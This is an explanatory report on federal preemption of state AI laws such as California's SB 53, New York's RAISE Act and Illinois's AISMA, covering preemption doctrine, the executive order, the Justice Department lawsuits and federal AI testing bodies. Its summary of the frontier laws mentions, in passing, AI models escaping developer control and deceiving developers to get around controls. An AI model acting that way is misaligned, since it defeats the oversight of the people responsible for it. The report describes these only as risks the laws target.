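# Federal preemption of state AI laws and statutory powers for government AI evaluation bodies

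## What are federal preemption, AI evaluation bodies and accreditation?

In the United States, Congress and state legislatures can both regulate the same company on the same subject. Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law, either because the two conflict or because Congress has chosen to regulate alone. An AI evaluation body is a government office that tests AI models, for instance to see whether they could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Accreditation is an authority's formal finding that a private organisation is competent and impartial enough to do such testing or to audit a company's safety practices.

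A San Francisco company that trains one of the most capable AI models is called a "frontier developer" and must follow a California law, SB 53. *California's SB 53*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as the first state statute to target frontier AI safety specifically. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the company's main duties are to publish a framework for managing the risks of its models, post a report before it offers a new model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a company that does not comply, according to another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025).

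Suppose Congress passes a statute that bars states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. This is similar to a House draft with a three-year preemption period, which Kelley (2026) reported on in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. SB 53 would stay in the California code, but the state could no longer enforce the parts that the federal statute covered.

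### Three forms of preemption

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. The clause only determines which law prevails, so Congress's power to legislate must come from elsewhere in the Constitution, usually its power over commerce among the states. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), sorts the ways federal law displaces state law into express, field and conflict preemption.

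The simplest kind of preemption is express preemption, in which Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. For example, the Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from imposing slaughterhouse requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. California imposed such requirements, and in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) the Supreme Court held that the federal act preempted them, even though a slaughterhouse could have obeyed both sets of rules.

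The effect of such a clause depends on its wording. Courts give a wide reach to a clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject, and a narrower one to a clause that displaces state law only once a federal rule is "covering" the subject. In a 1993 railway case under the narrower wording, federal speed limits blocked a claim that a train had been going too fast, but a claim about poor warning devices at the crossing survived. A ban on state "requirements" normally includes the common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue for damages. But when a boating statute barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation", the Supreme Court read the phrase to mean only statutes and regulations, so the lawsuits could go ahead.

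Courts can find field preemption without such a clause, where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress has left the states no room. For example, a state may not add its own nuclear reactor safety rules, even ones that would complement the federal rules. But in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that blocked new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about storage for spent fuel, because the state's concern was economic, not radiation safety. Courts are also reluctant to find that Congress has occupied a field. Adkins and colleagues explain that a long and intricate federal scheme is not enough by itself.

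Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. Federal law requires generic drug makers to use the same label as the brand-name drug. Patients sued some of these makers under state law for not adding warnings. The Supreme Court held in 2011 and 2013 that the makers could not satisfy both duties, and it rejected the argument that they could have stopped selling the drug.

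Preemption also covers state law that obstructs what Congress was trying to do, even where a company could obey both state and federal law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other passive restraints. The Court rejected a state lawsuit over a missing driver's airbag because allowing it would have taken that choice away. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called on the Court to abandon this "obstacle" reasoning, which they see as guesswork about purposes that Congress never enacted. As of 2023, this was a minority view on the Court.

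### Floors, ceilings and the clauses around them

The airbag rules worked as a federal ceiling, which bars states from setting stricter or different rules on the same matter. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. Federal law on electronic payments is a floor, so a stricter state law remains valid if it gives consumers more protection. If SB 53 required more than a new federal law on the same subject, it would remain in force under a floor but be preempted under a ceiling.

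A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing laws for a fixed period, without necessarily replacing those laws with federal rules. The best-known AI moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate struck it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) points out that the proposal named no federal agency to take over the states' work.

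A sunset is an expiry date in a statute. Preemption makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it, so a ceiling with a three-year sunset would normally only suspend SB 53. California could enforce the law again after three years unless Congress renewed the ceiling.

A savings clause is the part of a preemption statute that lists the state laws it leaves in force. In an AI bill, it might protect general consumer law or the right of injured people to sue. But a savings clause does not always protect the lawsuits it appears to cover. The car safety statute in *Geier* had one, which said that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. Partly because of that clause, the Court held that the statute's express ban did not reach the airbag lawsuit. The Court still barred the lawsuit, holding that it conflicted with the purpose of the federal rules.

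Where a federal statute leaves room for doubt, courts sometimes lean towards the states. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), a dispute over grain warehouses, the Supreme Court laid down that federal law does not displace the states' historic powers over health, safety and welfare "unless that was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". Lawyers call this the presumption against preemption. (It did not do much for state law in *Rice* itself, where the Court found the purpose clear enough on most points.)

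It is unclear how strong the presumption is today. The Court has called it a cornerstone in some cases and ignored it in others. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption has no role where a statute contains an express preemption clause. Adkins and colleagues list four federal appeals courts that have followed that suggestion, and one that still applies the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated. Congress would most likely include an express clause in a bill preempting state AI laws, so judges are less likely to use the presumption to protect those laws if the bill is vague.

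### What Congress may not order states to do

Congress can displace a state's law, but under the anti-commandeering rule it cannot give orders to the state's legislature. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A 1992 federal statute had made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" sports betting, without making the betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey repealed part of its betting ban in 2014, and the sports leagues sued to stop it. Seven of the nine justices found the federal provision unconstitutional. The Court held that the rule applies even when Congress only tells states what not to do, rejecting as empty the leagues' distinction between that and the more severe step of forcing states to act.

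A valid preemption provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives to Congress, and it must be best read as a rule for private actors. The betting provision failed the second test because it gave private people no right to take bets and imposed no duty on them to refrain. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 passes. The Court explained that in substance it gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints, even though it is worded as an order to the states not to "enact or enforce any law" on fares, routes and services.

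So a bill that puts safety duties on AI developers and frees them from further state duties is on firm constitutional ground, however Congress phrases it. A moratorium that sets no federal duties is less certain. Hung argues that such a ban raises the same constitutional concern as commandeering, because it shuts states out of matters they have long governed, such as civil rights and consumer protection, and gives them no part in a federal scheme. Hung also concedes that the Court has never directly addressed such a ban. I think the obvious reply is the airline act, in which Congress also removed regulation and wanted to stop the states from reimposing it.

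However, airlines remained under some federal constraints, and a court could rely on that difference. A careful drafter would avoid the problem by writing the clause as a right that belongs to developers.

The rule also limits how Congress could use the states in a federal programme. Congress cannot order California's Office of Emergency Services to collect reports for the federal government, because *Printz v. United States* (1997) barred it from requiring state officials to run federal programmes. It can offer states a choice, as in the federal law on surface coal mining, which lets a state run the programme itself or leave it entirely to the federal government.

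### Four public roles

Displacing state law leaves open who oversees AI at the federal level. Oversight consists of four separate jobs that people often talk about as one: writing standards, running evaluations, accrediting evaluators, and enforcing rules.

Suppose the public wants to know whether the San Francisco company's next model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Somebody has to write a standard that specifies what tasks the test contains, how hard the testers try to get around the model's safeguards, and what they report. Whoever runs the evaluation needs access to the model and people who understand virology. If private organisations do the testing (this report calls them assessors), somebody has to accredit them, which means checking that they are competent and independent of the company. Somebody also has to enforce the rules, by fining a company that refuses the test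 or by holding back a model that fails it.

These jobs call for different skills and legal powers. An office that is very good at testing may have no power to make a company hand over a model, and a prosecutor who can threaten large fines may not know what a good test looks like. SB 53 leaves most of the work to the company, which writes its own framework and assesses its own risks. The Attorney General enforces the law, and there is no accreditor.

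The federal agency closest to this work is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department that has not been responsible for enforcement against private companies. NIST has traditionally written standards and measurement methods, which private companies adopt voluntarily unless another law or a contract makes them binding. It has also run technical evaluations of products such as face recognition software, and it accredits testing and calibration laboratories through a voluntary programme.

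CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is part of NIST. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the centre's latest name. The page lists voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and help with voluntary standards. It does not list accrediting assessors or any power to make a company submit a model.

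### Why the questions are linked

Most proposals in Congress would take away some of the states' power over AI and replace it with some federal oversight. The House draft of June 2026 is typical. Alongside its three-year preemption of state laws, Kelley reported, it would put into statute federal programmes that have existed only by executive decision. It would also require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

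For the San Francisco company, a trade of this kind could replace duties that a state Attorney General enforces with either voluntary testing of its model or a mandatory test by an assessor it did not choose. The preemption clause might be identical in both cases.

A preemption clause can stop enforcement of SB 53 on the day the president signs the bill, but audits need a standard to audit against, assessors who have been found competent, and an agency that can act on a bad report. If these took two years to set up, three years of preemption would include one year of working federal oversight.

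If Congress gave CAISI the power to compel tests but wrote nothing about state law, developers could still argue in court that the federal scheme occupied the field or that SB 53 was an obstacle to it. California might well win, because courts are reluctant to infer field preemption from detailed regulation alone, but it would have to litigate. Sponsors who want a stronger testing body without displacing state law would still need to include a savings clause, drafted with *Geier* in mind.

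## Which state AI laws are at stake?

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 bills and 99 laws the year before. These counts come from *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a yearly review by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Technology companies cite this growth when they ask for a single federal rule. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for an industry association that wants "a consistent national approach", reported that nearly every state in session in 2026 had introduced AI legislation.

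Most of the 144 laws put no specific duties on the companies that build AI models. By MultiState's count, 67 deal with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), mostly by restricting who may make or spread them. Another 27 contain no mandates and do things like set up a study task force. A further 22 bind only public bodies. For example, a California law makes police disclose when they have used AI to write a report.

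That leaves 28 laws, about a fifth, with specific duties for private developers or deployers. A deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its business, such as a bank that buys software to screen loan applicants. MultiState does not split the 28 between the two groups, but probably far fewer than 28 put such duties on developers, because most of the laws cover a single profession or use. *The State of State AI* (2025), a narrower count by the Future of Privacy Forum, gives a similar result. It found 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private companies' AI work, of which 20 passed.

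The pace slowed a little in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, against 121 by the same date in 2025. Brennen's total for all of 2025 was 159, higher than MultiState's, because trackers disagree about what counts as an AI law. The number of states passing AI laws fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have deterred some states, but the states that had passed none did not obviously differ from the others in party control. The 2026 figures did not yet include California, which usually passes a batch of AI laws in the autumn.

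### The three frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk from the most capable models. California's SB 53 came first. It passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025.

When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she had already agreed changes with the legislature. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains that the changes brought the act into line with California's. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Illinois followed in July with AISMA, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as very similar to the other two apart from its audits.

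All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a developer of such a model whose revenues, combined with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The model must contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something like murder or theft. The laws therefore don't cover a hiring tool that discriminates against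 thousands of people or a chatbot that encourages one teenager to commit suicide.

The framework that a large frontier developer publishes must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The report on each new model must summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results. Developers can include this information in the system cards or model cards that companies already publish with their models. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

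Some information goes only to the state. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before the public sees it, so the laws require regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which are narrowly defined. If spies copied a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the company would not have to report the theft under these laws until it led to an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The only kind of incident that developers must report even if no harm has occurred is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

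The table compares the enacted texts, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AISMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Most duties 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
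| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| What large developers publish | Framework; report with each new model | Same, but the framework must give its description "in detail" | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
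| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, and a share of the office's costs | Disclosure statement every year, and a share of the agency's costs |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
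| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not registering | Attorney General; the agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Power to make rules | Only to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules | Yes, including new reporting and publication duties | No explicit power |

The differences in the table matter less than they might appear to, because a company that operates in all three states can prepare one framework and one report per model, and from January 2027 it will have to meet the 72-hour deadline anyway. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

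New York's requirements could later diverge from California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks and reports identical to California's, which is nearly right as the laws are now written. But New York's law requires detail, and the state's new office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. If the office wrote demanding rules, companies would in effect have to meet them nationwide, because they publish a single framework for the whole country.

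The states have also left room for federal rules. California and New York can each recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. A developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's reporting requirement, though New York still requires a copy of the report. Illinois goes further and accepts compliance with a federal law in place of compliance with all of AISMA, but only if that law also requires equivalent audits. Congress could therefore spare developers much of the duplication without preempting state law by passing rules as strict as the states'.

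California and Illinois protect employees who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities. The RAISE Act has no section on this. Brennen found that Connecticut adopted only the employee protections from the model in 2026, without the risk assessments or incident reports.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states together make up about 40% of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported from the signing of AISMA. No large developer is likely to give up that much business to avoid publishing a framework.

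### What Illinois's audits add

AISMA is the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. A company needs an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. That section requires a company to follow its own framework, so the auditor must examine what the company did as well as what it published. Suppose the San Francisco company commits in its framework to having a senior safety officer review every risk assessment before release. The auditor can ask for the unredacted records to check whether the reviews took place. The auditor's report must describe any material departures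 from the rules, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and set out the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

This fills a gap, since under the other two laws officials would usually need a whistleblower or an incident to learn that a company had ignored its framework. But AISMA does not require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe, so a company that follows a weak framework could get a clean report. The act also gives little guidance on how to audit, beyond referring to "generally accepted auditing standards" and "demonstrated competence". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers these terms too vague to guarantee a working system, especially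 as no Illinois agency has explicit power to fill in the details.

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws with a compliance record, and that record shows how little a company can publish and still comply. Bullock cites xAI, the company behind the Grok models, whose framework describes its approach to risk "in cursory and general terms". Its competitors' frameworks typically contain much more detail. Bullock thinks xAI still complies with the law, and that California has no realistic way to make it match its competitors' level of detail.

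The wording of the statute supports this reading. It requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but sets no minimum standard for the approach or the description. The penalties may even encourage companies to be vague. A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, so each precise promise adds a legal risk that it could mostly avoid by promising only to "consider appropriate safeguards".

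On the other hand, SB 53 was meant to be light. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them were reporting enough. Under the law, a company with a good framework can no longer drop or weaken it quietly. It has to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, and it faces a penalty for misleading claims about its compliance. Bullock, who wants stronger federal rules, also thinks the light approach was right for California. The xAI case is a good argument that disclosure laws need a minimum standard, but xAI is only one company, and its competitors' more detailed frameworks are now enforceable.

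The part of the law that works in private is much harder to judge, because the public cannot obtain incident reports or the summaries of internal risk through a records request. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised yearly figures on incidents, but only from 1 January 2027. The Attorney General's yearly figures on whistleblower reports start on the same date. So in December 2026 an outsider can read the frameworks and model reports, but cannot tell from official figures how many incidents companies have reported or whether the state did anything useful with the reports.

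The thresholds may also change. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must make the first of its yearly recommendations on whether the definitions still cover the right models and companies. It must align with any federal definition where that fits the law's purposes, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

### Training data, automated decisions and banned uses

California's AB 2013 covers far more developers than SB 53. It requires developers of generative AI systems, which produce things like text or images, to post documentation about the data used to train them. The requirement applies whether or not a system is dangerous. According to the summary of existing law in SB 53's legislative digest, published by CalMatters, it covers systems released since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians, and it applies again after a substantial modification.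 The first documents were due by 1 January 2026.

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered automated decisions, such as those about who gets a job or a loan. It was one of the first broad state AI laws and became a favourite example for opponents of state regulation. It would have required organisations that use "high-risk" systems to run risk-management programmes, and companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state delayed the act's start date from February to June 2026 amid heavy industry criticism. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026 while a lawsuit went ahead.

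The act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189 (often called SB 189), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

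Under Colorado's 2024 AI act, an employer using software to rank job applicants would have needed a programme to manage the risk that the software discriminated. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that the new act concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review. The employer must disclose that it uses such a tool, and if the tool materially influenced a rejection, CFO Dive reported, the employer has 30 days to describe the tool's role. Colorado is therefore no longer an example of a state imposing sweeping duties on AI. Brennen writes of a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination in 2026.

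Texas's HB 149, known as TRAIGA, bans particular uses of AI. For example, it prohibits developing or deploying a system with the intent of encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Because the law focuses on intent, an ordinary company can comply with it much more easily than with a duty to assess risks in advance. An earlier version was far more ambitious, but MultiState found that legislators limited many of its private-sector mandates to public bodies. They kept some broad transparency duties for private deployers.

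### Chatbots and children

Chatbots were the busiest area of state AI legislation in 2026, especially companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Brennen counted 14 that had become law by July. In 2025, only California and New York had passed such laws.

Most of the new laws build on those two. They require operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to deal with risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Of the 14 states that passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, Republicans fully controlled eight and Democrats six. Republican-backed bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight. A federal ban on all state AI laws would therefore block recent child safety laws in many Republican states,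 while a ban limited to the three frontier laws would leave them in force.

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 (Adam's Law), which amends the state's 2025 law on companion chatbots. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only US law that requires operators both to assess the risks to child users and to submit to independent child safety audits. The law also adds age verification and a default limit on how long a child can chat. These duties fall on the chatbot's operator, which may not be the company that trained the underlying model.

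## Can the president, federal agencies or the courts displace state AI laws without Congress?

The president cannot cancel a state law by signing an order, but a court can strike one down, and a federal agency can displace one if Congress has given it the power. President Trump has tried to use both routes. On 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium, he signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). Under the order, the administration must work with Congress to create a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until that standard exists, the order directs federal agencies to act against the most "onerous" state laws.

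The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. An executive order instructs the executive branch, and it overrides state law only if the president is using a power from one of those sources. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling by reconsidering the cases of certain Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the president could not set aside the state's rules of criminal procedure on his own authority.

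The president did not claim such a power in the December order, which does not void any state law. The order sets up a team to sue states, requires a list of onerous state laws, places conditions on federal grants, and assigns tasks to two regulators. It also calls for a legislative proposal, which the White House sent to Congress in March 2026. Under the order, the proposal had to leave some state laws alone, including child safety laws, but that exemption does not apply to the rest of the order, so the Justice Department can still sue over a child safety law.

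### The Justice Department's lawsuits

The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up on 9 January 2026. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group, the department was the only agency to meet its deadline.

The Task Force needed no new legal authority, since the department could already sue states over unconstitutional laws. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, points out that the department may also use any other legal basis.

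It used another basis in its first case, which concerned Colorado's 2024 act on automated decisions. xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims under the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026), xAI argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression. In xAI's view, the act would have forced developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's opinions on subjects such as racial justice.

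The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April with its own complaint. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race, sex and similar characteristics. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues' *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department argued that the act would compel developers to discriminate by requiring them to guard against unequal outcomes between groups. It also argued that the act authorised discrimination by making an exception for algorithms meant to advance diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

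The court halted enforcement with the state's consent, without deciding whether any of this was right. xAI, the department and Weiser jointly asked it to suspend the deadlines and cancel a hearing because legislators might soon replace the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung then protected companies from investigation and penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a temporary block, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Weiser had been sceptical of the act before the suit, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

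The state replaced the act in May, so the case set no precedent on whether an AI model's output is protected speech, whether a state may require developers to prevent discrimination, or how far a state can regulate a model built elsewhere.

It is unclear how much the suit contributed to the repeal. Colorado had already delayed the act once, and the joint request shows that a rewrite was under discussion when the department stepped in. The suit probably made it easier for the state to drop a law that many of its officials no longer wanted. A state committed to its law would have had less reason to agree to a pause.

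Minnesota did defend its law, a May 2026 ban on AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The ban passed both chambers almost unanimously. xAI sued on 29 July, three days before it was due to take effect. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the Justice Department backed the company in August with a statement of interest, a filing that lets the government give its views without becoming a party. The department objected that the ban defined intimate body parts more broadly than federal law does and would cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also cited the December order, although an executive order gives a court no ground for striking down a state law.

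The next day, Minnesota's attorney general asked the court to dismiss the case. A judge has denied xAI's request to block the ban, which took effect on 1 August.

In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Could a court strike down SB 53?

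Neither the Colorado act nor the Minnesota ban deals with catastrophic risk, and the equal protection argument does not obviously apply to SB 53, the RAISE Act or AISMA, which do not regulate how AI treats different groups. The order's suggestion about existing federal regulations is not much more promising, because Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety, which leaves little for the three laws to conflict with. A challenger would most likely rely on interstate commerce or free speech arguments.

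The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits the states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause, and its main purpose is to stop states from favouring their own businesses over those of other states. SB 53 gives a developer in Texas the same duties as one in San Francisco, so it does not favour California businesses.

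Courts can still strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if it burdens interstate commerce too much. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona so that the boxes would carry the state's name. The grower already packed them just across the border in California, and obeying would have meant building a new plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court sided with the grower, holding that an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. It thought Arizona's interest in its melons' reputation was too slight to justify the cost.

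According to the order, states also "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". The Supreme Court considered a similar objection in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mostly affected out-of-state farmers, who could not vote in California. The producers argued that a state may not control conduct outside its borders in this way. All nine justices refused to adopt such a general rule, which would have cast doubt on the many ordinary state laws that affect how companies behave in other states.

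The producers also lost under *Pike*, but only by five votes to four. Some justices in the majority thought that judges cannot weigh the cost of pork against the welfare of pigs, while others thought that the producers had not shown a substantial enough burden. Six justices still accepted that courts can balance burdens and benefits in such cases, so a company can still use *Pike* to challenge a state AI law.

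SB 53 would probably survive that test. The burden is light, since the largest developers already published similar documents and can use one version for every state. The benefit California claims, a lower risk of mass death, is much weightier than protecting the reputation of a state's melons.

A state law that required changes to the model itself would be easier to challenge. A pork producer can keep a separate herd for California, but training a model is so expensive that a developer will not want to train a second one for a single state. If Colorado required developers to correct a model's outputs for unequal effects on different groups, and Texas prohibited the same correction, a company with one model could not obey both. Courts have been most willing to use the dormant Commerce Clause against an even-handed law when states make incompatible demands like these. By contrast, a company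 can comply with all three frontier laws at once.

The First Amendment is a more serious risk for SB 53, because the law mostly imposes duties to publish information. The amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient when a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services. They are much stricter when a state makes a company express an opinion on a contested subject.

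California recently lost two cases over laws that fell on the wrong side of that line. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment. That part required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, which the court said forced them to reveal their opinions on controversial questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court objected to a California requirement that online services assess and report the risk that they would expose children to harmful content.

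A challenger would argue that SB 53 has the same defect because it makes developers give their views on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, which experts dispute. California's best reply is that the social media cases concerned judgments about what people may lawfully say, while a report on whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is closer to a safety report on a chemical plant. SB 53 also lets a developer describe whatever approach it takes, without having to agree that the risk is high. This reply seems stronger to me than the challenge, but both precedents would bind a trial judge in California and are hard to dismiss.

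Even a successful challenge might leave much of the law in force. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state resembles the duty to report workplace accidents, and the whistleblower protections do not require companies to say anything.

xAI has already used a compelled-speech argument against California's AB 2013, the law on training data, in a suit it filed in December 2025. Its argument in Colorado that a model is itself expression would do less against SB 53, which does not tell a developer what its model may say.

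### The list of onerous laws

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of onerous state AI laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws whose disclosure duties might violate the Constitution, a group that could include SB 53. The department missed the deadline, as Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April, and the Washington Legal Foundation found in June that the list was still unpublished.

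The list would have no legal effect on the laws it names. *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, by the law firm Baker Botts, advised companies to keep complying with state laws, including California's, because only a court could stop a state from enforcing them. But other parts of the order depend on the list. It would identify targets for the Task Force and the states that are to lose federal money, and it would start the time limit for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to act.

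The difficulty of the task may partly explain the delay. An official list would give every state on it a reason to sue, and it would need to include an explanation of what makes a law onerous. The Colorado act, the order's example of a bad law, no longer exists in that form.

### Conditions on broadband money

Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD) in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. About $21 billion was left over after the first round of state proposals, according to S&P Global. The December order directed the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", which pay for things other than building networks, such as teaching people to use the internet. It also directed all federal agencies to consider similar conditions on their other discretionary grants. A state that already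 had such a law could qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

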